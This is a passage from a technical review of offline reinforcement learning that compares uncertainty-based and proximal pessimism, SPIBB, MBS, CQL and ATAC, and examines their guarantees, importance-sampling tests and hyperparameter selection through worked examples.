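The policy with the highest estimate is C, which has a regret of 8. The infimum is 1 and the supremum is 7, so the bound is also 8 and is exact here. Subtracting the error limits from the estimates first leads to choosing B, which has a regret of 1. The best policy, A, now scores very low, but this hardly matters because B is nearly as good.

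Buckman and colleagues give a more extreme example with 1,000 actions. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 records. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and has a single record. At least one of these poor actions almost certainly has a recorded reward of 1, so one of them nearly always has the highest average. They argue that most real tasks are similar, because there are far more policies than data and most policies are bad.

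### Uncertainty penalties and closeness penalties

An uncertainty-aware algorithm subtracts $\alpha U(\pi)$ from each estimate. $U(\pi)$ is a high-probability limit on the error, added up over the states that $\pi$ visits in the fitted model. The bound becomes

$$\inf_\pi \Big( [v(\pi^*) - v(\pi)] + (1+\alpha)\,U(\pi) \Big) + (1-\alpha) \sup_\pi U(\pi)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, there is no penalty, and the guarantee is good only if the data are informative about every policy. With $\alpha = 1$, the supremum disappears, and the data need only be informative about one good policy.

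A proximal algorithm instead penalises distance from the empirical policy $\hat{\pi}_\mathcal{D}$, which takes each action as often as it appears in the data for that state. The penalty in each state is

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \hat{\pi}_\mathcal{D})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. Buckman and colleagues derive this penalty from $U(\pi)$ in three steps:

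1. They split $U(\pi)$ into the uncertainty of the empirical policy and the difference between the two policies. The first part is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice.
2. The difference depends on how much $\pi$ changes each action's probability, weighted by the uncertainty about that action and what follows it.
3. They replace every action's uncertainty with the largest possible value and ignore the reduction in uncertainty from taking some actions less often.

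They conclude that proximal algorithms are uncertainty-aware algorithms with a trivial uncertainty function. This depends on the second half of step 3, because if reductions counted and every action were equally uncertain, the reductions would cancel the increases and leave no penalty. A proximal penalty therefore treats every change as a move from known actions to unknown ones, which is reasonable for data from one nearly deterministic policy but not for a large dataset of random actions.

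The theoretical penalty is also very large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, yet with $\alpha = 1$, moving 1 per cent of the probability in one state incurs a penalty of 100. Any $\alpha$ of 0.01 or more makes the algorithm copy the data.

A smaller penalty allows improvement but does not shrink as data accumulate. In a single state, moving probability to the best action is worthwhile only if the gap in Q-values exceeds the penalty coefficient. The table applies a coefficient of 2.8 to the four-action state from earlier sections, with estimated Q-values of 1.0, 1.5, 4.0 and −2.0. The counts are first 50, 12, 3 and 0.5, and then a hundred times higher. Every estimate is correct with the high counts, but with the low counts the true value of $a_3$ is 0.

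| Rule | Policy, low counts | True value | Policy, high counts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.45 |
| Proximal penalty | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.45 | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 3.25 |
| Count penalty, $\beta = 8$ | always $a_1$ | 1.0 | always $a_3$ | 4.0 |
| SPIBB, $N_\wedge = 5$ | 0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.85 | always $a_3$ | 4.0 |

The proximal penalty is too weak for the small dataset and too strong for the large one. Raising its coefficient to 3.5 would improve the small-dataset result to 0.85 but reduce the large-dataset result to 2.05. A proximal algorithm may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

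### Why SPIBB fits both families

Buckman and colleagues cite the SPIBB paper under both proximal and uncertainty-aware methods. This is partly explained by their appendix, where they group SPIBB itself with the proximal methods and mention that Laroche and colleagues also ran an uncertainty-aware algorithm as a comparison.

SPIBB has features of both approaches. Its restriction is proximal because the policy must match the baseline, but it applies only to state-action pairs with low counts. Galesloot and colleagues describe SPIBB as restricting the policy to the baseline where uncertainty is high, and Engelen and colleagues call the pairs in its bootstrapped set uncertain.

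Soft-SPIBB connects the two approaches, because its budget would simply limit total variation from the baseline policy if its count-based error were the same for every action.

Buckman and colleagues also state that the restrictions in the proximal methods they list, including SPIBB, are upper bounds on total variation, so their proximal theorem can justify them all. This is not true of SPIBB, because where every action is well sampled, it allows any change without penalty, even a total variation of 1. For the same reason, SPIBB avoids the main weakness of proximal methods. As data accumulate, every action that the baseline takes eventually passes the threshold, and only actions that it never takes remain excluded.

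### The gridworld and MinAtar tests

Buckman and colleagues compared both families with imitation and with an unpenalised algorithm on a grid of 64 squares with four actions. Moves went in a random direction 20 per cent of the time. In one experiment, they kept the dataset at 2,000 transitions, about eight per state-action pair, and varied the data-collecting policy from random to optimal. In a second, they increased the dataset from 1 transition to 200,000, collected by a policy that acted at random half the time. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

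The results matched the theory. The uncertainty-aware algorithm did best overall and approached the optimum as the dataset grew. The proximal algorithm did somewhat better than imitation but levelled off below the optimum.

The grid was a favourable test for a count penalty. Every action gave a reward, averaging 0.75, so the agent could earn a good return without entering poorly sampled regions. On the SPIBB grid, where only the goal gave a reward, a similar penalty worked at just one of the settings Laroche and colleagues tried. Buckman and colleagues also chose $\alpha = 1$ by a manual search, although they point out that tuning $\alpha$ requires evaluations that an offline user cannot run.

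They then trained neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per dataset and three runs per setting. In these experiments they implemented only the proximal family. Buckman and colleagues knew of no valid uncertainty function for neural networks, because an update for one state changes the estimates for others and counts lose their usual meaning.

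The proximal algorithm matched imitation when the data came from a near-optimal policy and beat it when the data were more varied. On *Freeway*, however, it barely beat imitation, even where the unpenalised algorithm was nearly optimal. The neural experiments therefore support using some pessimism rather than none, but they do not test whether it is better to base that pessimism on uncertainty than on closeness to the data.

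### A filter on states and actions

The marginalized behavior supported (MBS) algorithms of Liu and colleagues apply their threshold $b$ to $\hat{\mu}(x,a)$, a state-action pair's estimated share of the dataset, or its density when states are continuous. The result is a filter:

$$\zeta(x,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{\mu}(x,a) \geq b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training target multiplies each Q-value in the next state by the filter:

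$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \zeta(x',a')\,Q(x',a')$$

In the Q-iteration version, MBS-QI, the final policy takes the action with the highest filtered value. The policy-iteration version, MBS-PI, replaces the maximum with an average under the current policy.

In the four-action state with a threshold of five records, $a_3$ and $a_4$ get a value of zero. The highest remaining value is 1.5, so the target is 1.35 at $\gamma = 0.9$, slightly below SPIBB-DQN's 1.485.

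### Two problems that mislead the other methods

Liu and colleagues tested the finite versions of these algorithms on two small problems, one lasting two steps and the other, a "combination lock" with two actions, lasting ten. They ran each algorithm 100 times per dataset size, with a threshold of ten records for MBS, and counted how often it found the best policy.

BCQ failed on the combination lock, and so did BEAR, whose finite version is the same as BCQ with a nonzero threshold. SPIBB failed on the two-step problem when it had to estimate the baseline. Both MBS algorithms succeeded on both problems.

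A simpler example shows both kinds of failure. A safe action always pays 0.3, while a risky action leads to a rare state 5 per cent of the time. In that state, the baseline takes action $g$ 10 per cent of the time and otherwise takes an action worth nothing. Action $g$ pays 10 with probability 0.1, so it is worth 1 on average. The data contain twenty records of the risky action. Nineteen paid nothing, and one led to the rare state, where the baseline took $g$ and received 10. There is no discounting, and the estimated values of unrecorded actions start at zero.

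| Method | Value given to the rare state | Value given to the risky action | Choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ or BEAR | 10 | 0.5 | risky | 0.05 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 10 | 0.5 | risky | 0.05 |
| SPIBB, known baseline | 1 | 0.05 | safe | 0.3 |
| MBS | 0 | 0 | safe | 0.3 |

With only one recorded visit, the estimated baseline always takes $g$, so copying it gives the lucky reward full weight. The known baseline gives that reward a weight of 0.1, so SPIBB with a known baseline withstands the failure that affects BCQ and BEAR, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

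### When zero is the wrong value

Zero is a pessimistic value only if returns cannot be negative, as Liu and colleagues assume. In the four-action state, the filter raises the value of $a_4$ from −2 to 0. If the two well-sampled actions had values of −1 and −0.5, the actions with too little data would have the highest values after filtering.

Assigning a value of zero to rarely sampled choices can also do harm when all returns are positive. Suppose a robot's baseline takes a direct route with a return of 1 half the time, and otherwise takes a corridor that leads at random to one of five rooms. Every room always gives a return of 10, so the baseline averages 5.5. The data contain forty trips down the corridor, eight to each room. With a threshold of ten records, MBS gives every room a value of zero, so the robot always takes the direct route and gets a return of 1. SPIBB copies the baseline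 inside the rooms but keeps their estimated value of 10, so it always chooses the corridor.

MBS also cannot rank the actions in a state where every action fails the filter, because all the filtered values are zero. If random noise takes the agent to such a state, the agent may choose any action, whereas SPIBB would copy the baseline. MBS protects the agent mainly by keeping it away from these states, which is not always possible.

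### The error bound for MBS

The main theorem compares the policy $\hat{\pi}$ from MBS-PI with any policy $\tilde{\pi}$ that spends at most a share $\epsilon_\zeta$ of its discounted time on filtered pairs. With high probability,

$$v(\tilde{\pi}) - v(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; C H^3 \big( S_n + 6V_{max}\,\epsilon_\mu + 8\sqrt{\epsilon_\mathcal{F}} \big) + H^2 \big( 3V_{max}\,\gamma^{K-1} + 2C\epsilon_\Pi \big) + H\,V_{max}\,\epsilon_\zeta$$

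Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $K$ is the number of evaluation rounds. The sampling error $S_n$ is proportional to $V_{max}$, shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions $n$, and grows slowly with the numbers of candidate Q-functions and policies, which the proof assumes are finite. The terms $\epsilon_\mathcal{F}$ and $\epsilon_\Pi$ measure how badly those candidates fit the filtered updates, and $\epsilon_\mu$ is the total variation distance between the estimated and true data distributions. The constant $C$ equals $U/b$, where $U$ is the highest probability that any policy can give a pair at any step and $b$ is the threshold.

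Liu and colleagues' theorem achieves what Buckman and colleagues want from pessimistic methods. It requires the data to cover only one good policy, whereas earlier theory required them to cover every policy. Unlike SPIBB's improvement theorem, it also applies to continuous states and allows for errors in the density estimate.

That allowance is very strict. With a fixed starting state ($U = 1$), $b = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the density term is 6 million times $V_{max}\,\epsilon_\mu$. Keeping it below a tenth of $V_{max}$ requires an $\epsilon_\mu$ of less than 0.00000002, which is far smaller than the 0.0001 weight of a single record in a dataset of 10,000.

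In a finite problem, the bound becomes useless if the filter admits even one pair that the behaviour policy never visits. Then $\epsilon_\mu$ is at least $b$, so the density term is at least $6U V_{max}/(1-\gamma)^3$, or 6,000 times $V_{max}$ in this example.

The theorem also conflicts with using $b$ as a count. On the two small problems, $b$ was set to $10/n$, which is always ten records. But $C$ then grows in proportion to $n$, so the sampling term grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of shrinking. With a fixed $b$, the sampling term shrinks, but a pair whose share of the data is below $b$ stays excluded however many records it has. Each room in the corridor example could have a thousand records and still be treated as unsupported.

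Liu and colleagues also derive a safe-improvement result for finite problems. It requires $b$ to be no larger than the smallest share of any state-action pair, so with an accurate density estimate, the filter excludes no action that the behaviour policy takes. SPIBB's theorem doesn't need this condition because SPIBB allows rare pairs and copies the baseline on them.

### MBS on CartPole and Hopper

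The closest test of MBS against SPIBB-DQN used CartPole with states divided into 10,000 bins. Liu and colleagues collected 10,000 transitions with a near-optimal policy that acted at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. They used SPIBB-DQN's training target, estimated the baseline from the data, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

At its best threshold, MBS was the only method that beat both behavioural cloning and unconstrained Q-learning at every noise level. But in the appendix, it tied with SPIBB, the strongest competitor, at most noise levels and thresholds, and was ahead only at its best threshold. Liu and colleagues chose that threshold by evaluating the trained policies, which an offline user cannot do.

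Binning the states allowed exact counts, so the experiment did not test pseudo-counts or density models. CartPole also suits the zero value, because every step with the pole upright earns 1, so no return can be negative.

MBS-QL, the version for continuous actions, is BCQ with the state filter described earlier, which rejects the least typical 2 per cent of states. The score used to measure how typical a state is adds a reconstruction error to a second penalty, so unusual states score high. As printed, the filter rejects low scores and would therefore remove the most typical states, probably because of a sign error in the write-up.

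Liu and colleagues compared MBS-QL with BCQ on the one-legged robot Hopper, using 100,000 transitions and five seeds. They generated noisy demonstrations with the procedure from the original BCQ paper by Fujimoto and colleagues, in which BCQ had clearly outperformed the demonstrator. In the new test, BCQ again found a good policy but lost it as training continued, while MBS-QL kept its performance. MBS-QL also did better than BCQ at all three limits on how far a network could shift the proposed actions.

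The comparison suggests that the agent should avoid unfamiliar states as well as stay close to recorded actions. However, it does not isolate the filter's effect, because MBS-QL also changed how BCQ samples actions for its targets. A filter that always rejects 2 per cent of the data measures only how unusual a state is relative to the others, so it still rejects the most unusual 2 per cent when the dataset has grown enough to sample them well.

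### Direct comparisons of neural methods

Fujimoto and colleagues describe SPIBB-DQN in their 2019 Atari benchmark but did not run it. They explain that no implementation for deep networks existed that worked without pseudo-counts, and that adding pseudo-counts would require many design choices. They also left out BEAR, partly because it needs continuous actions.

The benchmark covered nine games, with 10 million transitions per game and three seeds per algorithm. Discrete BCQ did best on all nine. KL-Control, which penalises departures from a learned copy of the behaviour policy, often started well and then failed as its value estimates collapsed. DQN, REM and QR-DQN (which estimates the distribution of returns) do not discourage such departures and did poorly overall.

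These results show that staying close to the data helps, but they don't show how a count-based method would compare. BCQ also had the advantage that it could drop most of the behaviour policy's random actions, whereas SPIBB-DQN would have copied them if its pseudo-counts were too low.

A later Atari benchmark in *d3rlpy* (2021), an offline reinforcement learning library, compares BCQ, CQL, QR-DQN and an older Q-learning method, again without SPIBB. More recently, Delgrange and colleagues tested their safe-improvement method on 57 Atari games, where it matched or exceeded PPO, a standard online algorithm. Their agents kept collecting data during training, so the results do not show how the method compares with SPIBB-DQN on a fixed dataset.

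*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compares three offline algorithms with an existing control policy. The table shows the average change relative to that policy over five seeds. The estimated value comes from fitted Q evaluation, which trains another Q-function on recorded data to predict a policy's long-term return.

| Measure | CQL | BCQ | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
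| Estimated long-term value | +23.0% | +10.5% | +9.9% |
| Throttling duration | −3.2% | −7.7% | −0.6% |
| Immediate reward | −114.2% | +0.6% | −2.9% |

CQL has by far the highest estimated value, but its immediate reward ranged from 17 per cent above the existing policy to 226 per cent below it. BCQ's stayed between 4 per cent above and 2 per cent below. A low immediate reward can be worthwhile if it leads to larger rewards later, so CQL's estimate may still be right. But a user who chose the algorithm with the highest estimate would repeat the mistake in the three-policy example, where C looked best because its value was the most uncertain.

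### How good must the uncertainty estimate be?

Buckman and colleagues expected that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would make proximal methods obsolete. Six years later, the evidence is mixed. The ensemble method MSG clearly beat IQL on the large antmaze tasks, but another ensemble method, SAC-N, did worse than plain imitation on the pen task's small set of human demonstrations. ReBRAC-v2, from 2026, still penalises distance from the data.

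The three-policy example shows how accurate an uncertainty estimate has to be. With the correct penalties, the algorithm chooses B. Lowering the penalty for C from 7 to 3 doesn't change the choice, because C then scores 6 and B still scores 7. At a penalty of 1, C scores 8 and the algorithm chooses it, with a regret of 8. Overestimating the uncertainty of B can also lead to the wrong choice. If the penalty for B rises from 1 to 8, B scores 0 and the algorithm again chooses C.

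The penalties can therefore be inexact, as long as they are high enough for every bad policy that looks good and low enough for at least one good policy. The first condition is much harder to check, because it concerns actions with little or no data. A density model or an ensemble can rank most state-action pairs correctly and still make the penalty too low for the one policy that the algorithm chooses.

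A proximal penalty meets the second condition automatically if the data come from a competent policy, because copying that policy incurs no penalty. Staying close to the data is therefore safer when the data are narrow and nobody can test the uncertainty estimate. When the data are varied or the behaviour policy is poor, staying close forgoes more possible improvement, and even a rough uncertainty estimate may be worth using.

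## Can a neural-network method still promise to beat the baseline?

Without visit counts, a neural-network method can still be guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline, but only under other conditions that are hard to meet. Adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC) needs a critic network that can represent the true Q-values. A statistical test on held-out data needs the baseline's action probabilities and, in practice, short episodes. The safe-improvement theorem for conservative Q-learning (CQL) still depends on counts and covers only finite problems.

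### The theorem for conservative Q-learning

CQL lowers the Q-values of actions its policy prefers and raises those of recorded actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that in a finite problem this amounts to maximising the return in the fitted model $\hat{M}$ minus a penalty for departing from the data. The penalty is proportional to a coefficient $\alpha$ and to the average over states of

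$$D(x) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a|x)^2}{\hat{\pi}_b(a|x)} - 1$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_b$ is the empirical baseline, the action frequencies in the data. $D$ is 0 if the new policy copies the empirical baseline and grows as the policy favours rarer actions. In the four-action state from earlier sections, always taking $a_3$, whose baseline probability is 0.2, gives $D = 1/0.2 - 1 = 4$.

The theorem says that, with high probability, the new policy performs no worse than the empirical baseline minus a slack of

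$$\zeta = c\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,(D(x)+1)}{N_\mathcal{D}(x)}}\right] - \big(\rho(\pi,\hat{M}) - \rho(\hat{\pi}_b,\hat{M})\big)$$

$N_\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the number of recorded visits to state $x$, and the average is over the states that the new policy visits in the fitted model. The constant $c$ grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. As in SPIBB's theorem, the formula subtracts the gain that the fitted model predicts.

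Only the state count appears explicitly, but $D$ also depends on the action count. If the policy always takes action $a$ in state $x$, then $D(x)+1 = 1/\hat{\pi}_b(a|x)$, and the fraction under the root becomes $|\mathcal{A}|/N_\mathcal{D}(x,a)$. The slack is therefore large for the same rare state-action pairs on which SPIBB copies the baseline.

The bound is also about as loose as SPIBB's. Suppose the roughly 180,000 transitions in the largest SPIBB grid datasets were spread evenly over the 25 squares. With the same concentration bound as in the SPIBB proof, the first term would be at least 126, although no return in this task exceeds 1. Raising $\alpha$ cannot remove this term, which stays at $c\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|/N_\mathcal{D}(x)}$ even when $\alpha$ is so large that the policy copies the data and both $D$ and the predicted gain fall to zero.

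The theorem also compares the new policy only with the empirical baseline, which can differ greatly from the true one in rarely visited states.

For neural networks, Kumar and colleagues extend a different result, that CQL does not overestimate its policy's value. They treat the network as linear in its weights and analyze one small gradient step at a time. The result also requires an $\alpha$ large enough to cancel the network's errors, and calculating that $\alpha$ requires the exact values that the network only approximates. Even then, a lower bound on value does not imply improvement, because a policy guaranteed to be worth at least 2 may still be worse than a baseline worth 3.

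CQL as implemented uses no counts. It tunes $\alpha$ automatically for continuous actions and fixes it by hand for Atari games. In tests on three tasks, CQL's value estimates were below the true returns. But on one dataset for a simulated hand that twirls a pen, CQL scored 39.2, lower than behavioural cloning's 56.9.

### Pessimism about the gain

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the comparison with the behaviour policy $\mu$ into ATAC's training. For a policy $\pi$ and a critic $f$, which assigns a value to every state-action pair, define

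$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mu}\big[f(x,\pi) - f(x,a)\big]$$

where $f(x,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the policy's actions in $x$. This is how much better the policy's actions look than the recorded ones. Training is a game in which the policy moves first and the critic responds. The critic minimises $\mathcal{L}(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared Bellman error on the data. It therefore looks for values that roughly fit the data but make the policy look as bad as possible compared with $\mu$. The policy then maximises $\mathcal{L}$ against that critic.

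Copying the behaviour policy is always a safe move in this game, for the following reasons:

1. If $\pi = \mu$, the two terms in $\mathcal{L}$ have the same average, so $\mathcal{L} = 0$ for every critic.
2. For any policy, the true Q-function has no Bellman error, and with that critic $\mathcal{L}$ equals $1-\gamma$ times the policy's true gain over $\mu$.
3. The critic that minimises the combined objective cannot give a higher $\mathcal{L}$ than the true Q-function does, so the $\mathcal{L}$ that the policy maximises is a lower bound on this scaled gain.
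4. The policy can get at least 0 by copying $\mu$. The policy with the highest lower bound therefore has a true gain of at least 0.

The argument works for every $\beta \geq 0$. At $\beta = 0$, the critic does not use the rewards, and ATAC becomes a form of imitation. A larger $\beta$ forces the critic to fit the recorded outcomes, so it is less able to undervalue a good change to the policy.

Most penalty methods use a pessimistic estimate of a policy's value, which Cheng and colleagues call absolute pessimism. ATAC uses relative pessimism, a pessimistic estimate of the difference in value between the policy and the behaviour policy. Suppose a baseline chooses "go" 90 per cent of the time and "wait" otherwise. Waiting is worth 1, but the data are consistent with "go" being worth 0, 3 or 6.

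| Policy | Value if "go" is worth 0 | 3 | 6 | Lowest value | Lowest gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the baseline | 0.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always go | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Always wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4.5 |

Absolute pessimism leads to the policy "always wait", which is worth 1.8 less than the baseline if "go" is worth 3. Relative pessimism keeps the baseline policy, as SPIBB would if both actions were rare in the data.

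### What the guarantee assumes

The argument holds only if the set of possible critics includes the true Q-function of every policy that ATAC might choose, and the set of possible policies includes the behaviour policy. In the earlier example of the cart near a ledge, the data contain no forward moves at 9.5 metres. A flexible critic can give that move its true value of −10 without contradicting any record, so the policy learns to stop. If the critic must give similar values at 8.5 and 9.5 metres, it cannot do this, and the guarantee fails. The kernel pseudo-count failed in this example for the same reason.

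With $n$ transitions, the loss against the behaviour policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \frac{\beta V_{max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)\,n}$$

plus an optimisation error. The number $d$ measures the variety of possible critics and policies. Both terms shrink with more data as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than $n$, which is why the guarantee covers a range of settings. The formula contains the size of the whole dataset and no count for individual states. Liu and colleagues' bound for MBS also applies to continuous states, but it needs an almost exact density estimate.

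ATAC's bound is still loose. If we ignore the constants it leaves out, keeping the first term below a tenth of $V_{max}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ takes a million transitions for each unit of $d$. Even $d = 10$, which allows only about 2,000 combinations of critic and policy at 90 per cent confidence, would require 10 million transitions.

The deep-learning version approximates the game and keeps its objective, but it loses the guarantee. It trains two critics and a policy network by gradient descent, with the policy learning a thousand times more slowly than the critics so that they have time to respond. The theorem assumes a policy-optimisation method with a proven limit on its total error, and it applies to a mixture of all the policies from training. The implementation uses Adam, a standard optimiser with no such proof for neural networks, and returns a single policy.

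### ATAC's results

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 D4RL datasets with ten random seeds each. They also report the behaviour policy's score, and the table shows how many datasets each algorithm beat it on. For ATAC and its absolute-pessimism version, the scores are medians over the seeds.

| Data | Datasets | ATAC | ATAC, best checkpoint | Absolute pessimism | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
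| Three simulated robots | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Robot hand, expert policy | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot hand, human or cloned | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight failures were large. On the human pen demonstrations, the behaviour policy scored 207.8 and ATAC 53.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' actions depended on earlier events, so ATAC's policies, which use only the current state, could not copy them. That dataset is also small, so sampling error may have contributed.

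On data for the Hopper robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy at almost every $\beta$ except very large ones. In one case it succeeded with $\beta$ anywhere from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range. This is good evidence that relative pessimism makes the choice of $\beta$ less critical. However, these results use the best of nine checkpoints from each run, and choosing a checkpoint requires testing in the simulator. Medians over seeds also give little information about the worst runs.

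### Testing the policy before deployment

The held-out test described earlier works with any learning algorithm. The user computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return from data kept out of training, and deploys the policy only if that bound exceeds the baseline's return.

For sequences of decisions, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) uses importance sampling, which multiplies each held-out trajectory's return by

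$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t|x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|x_t)}$$

The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return if the user knows the baseline's action probabilities and the baseline has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

The difficulty is that the weight is a product over time steps. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy takes the first 80 per cent of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The average square of these factors is 1.36, so the variance of the weight after $H$ steps is $1.36^H - 1$. The last column gives the standard error of the estimate from 10,000 trajectories when every return is exactly 1, so that the error comes only from the weights.

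| Steps | Variance of the weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 468 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | 22 |

The one-step variance equals $D$ in CQL's theorem, so policies that CQL penalises heavily are also hard to test. SPIBB-DQN's policies are easier to test than plain DQN's because each copied action has a weight of 1. In the four-action state, $D$ is 0.93 for SPIBB-DQN and 4 for DQN.

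Small changes to the baseline can still be tested over long episodes. In the HCPI implementation that Laroche and colleagues used for comparison, the candidate policies are mixtures of the trained policy and the baseline. A mixture with 90 per cent baseline would take the first action 53 per cent of the time, and its importance weight would have a variance of only 0.2 after 50 steps. However, the user would get only a small part of the possible improvement.

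The confidence bound also depends on assumptions. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) describes computing it with a concentration inequality, Student's t-test or a statistical bootstrap. The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, but a few importance weights are often extremely high. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) therefore calls an algorithm that uses the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe", meaning it would be safe if a false but reasonable assumption were true.

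In the 50-step example, most datasets would miss the rare trajectories with very high weights, so the estimate would usually be too close to zero. This only favours the baseline when returns are positive, but when they are negative, as on the antenna task, it makes the new policy look better than it is, and a t-test may accept it. Adding a constant to make every return positive avoids this particular error.

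A value estimate can reduce the variance of importance sampling. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance sampling with a learned Q-function. On Mountain Car, a standard control task, the combined method produced much larger improvements than importance sampling alone, mainly because importance sampling alone could not accept policies that differed much from the baseline. With 5,000 trajectories, the combined method was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same confidence setting.

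Testing several candidates requires a stricter bound for each, because the chance of a lucky estimate grows with the number of candidates. With eleven independent tests at a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one false success can reach 43 per cent. *Policy Learning with Abstention* divides the permitted error among the candidates. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses simultaneous bounds to decide how many responses a language model should generate before keeping the one with the highest score. It chooses a single response unless a larger number has a positive lower bound on improvement. Its no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not strictly hold for any finite dataset.

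Repeated updates cause a similar problem. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a driving policy whenever the candidate's lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, and expects steady improvement. But with a 5 per cent error rate per update, the chance of accepting at least one worse policy in twenty independent updates could be as high as 64 per cent. The rule also ignores the uncertainty in the current policy's estimate.

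### Shields and improvement operators

Some recent guarantees apply only to finite problems. Galesloot and colleagues add to SPIBB a shield that removes actions that might lead to a known unsafe state. They calculate an interval for each transition probability from the counts, then use those intervals to find the lowest possible probability of reaching a target safely. The shield allows an action if that probability is high enough. SPIBB then improves on a shielded baseline, which never takes the removed actions.

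Each experiment was run 1,000 times on four benchmarks. On the largest, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Part of this advantage comes from information that the shield requires and ordinary SPIBB does not use, namely which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On an icy grid with 64 states, if each action has three possible outcomes, an interval calculated from ten records extends about 0.69 either side of the estimate. With so little data, the shield must rely mainly on the information about which transitions are possible.

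The improvement guarantee also changes, because it compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. Suppose the original baseline takes an unsafe action 70 per cent of the time, a second action 30 per cent and a third never. If the second and third actions both pass the safety check, the shield divides the 70 per cent equally between them. SPIBB must then take the third action 35 per cent of the time, although the data contain no record of it and it may earn very little reward even if it is safe.

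*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* studies rules that shift a policy towards actions with higher Q-values. Such a shift is guaranteed to improve the policy if the Q-values are exact. If they are inexact, the analysis assumes normally distributed errors with mean zero, which is doubtful offline because training selects overestimated actions. The theory is presented for finite state and action spaces, so the gains reported for neural-network methods, including ReBRAC, are experimental results without a guarantee.

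### Choosing settings without the environment

Researchers usually tune settings such as $N_\wedge$, penalty size and ensemble size by running the trained policies in the true environment, which an offline user cannot do. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most offline papers report results for the best settings. Cheng and colleagues also chose $\beta$ this way, separately for each dataset and version of ATAC. Published scores therefore show what a method can achieve when someone already knows the right setting.

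*RAMBO-RL* (2022) reports results for both kinds of selection. Its offline rule picks the setting with the lowest sum of the average Q-value and that average's variance late in training. Settings chosen this way performed worse than those chosen in the simulator. The rule guards against inflated values, but it can reject a good policy. For example, if two policies have accurate and stable values of 5 and 8, the rule chooses the one with a value of 5.

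Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) reported more encouraging results in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They found that offline algorithms are sensitive to their hyperparameters, but that with a careful choice of algorithm and value estimator, they could rank policies reliably without running them. The chosen policies came close to the best available, even on tasks with camera images and long episodes. However, a policy can be one of the better ones in a set and still not beat the baseline.

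The value estimator usually has its own settings, which Zhang and Jiang describe as a chicken-and-egg problem in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their selection method avoids such settings and worked on Atari and other discrete-action tasks. With continuous actions, poor critics reduced its performance, so Zhang and Jiang combined it with a conventional estimator.

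For short episodes, the user can use a held-out test to choose $N_\wedge$ as well as to approve the final policy. The user trains SPIBB-DQN at several thresholds, tests every policy with an adjusted bound, and keeps the baseline if none passes. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate, without a bound, would be risky. If twenty policies are all exactly as good as the baseline and each independent estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the policy with the highest estimate will appear better than the baseline by about 0.37 on average.

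For long episodes, Steier recommends measuring how well the data cover the new policy and not deploying it where coverage is poor. With a neural network, this measurement depends on the learned features, so it can miss the same details that a pseudo-count misses.

Cheng and colleagues suggest cautious online tuning instead. The user starts ATAC at $\beta = 0$, where it imitates the data, and raises $\beta$ gradually until performance drops. SPIBB-DQN could start from a very high $N_\wedge$ and lower it in the same way. If the baseline is known, this starting point would be safer than ATAC's, because the agent would run the baseline itself instead of a learned imitation. Neither procedure is fully offline, and the user learns that a step went too far only after deploying the worse policy.
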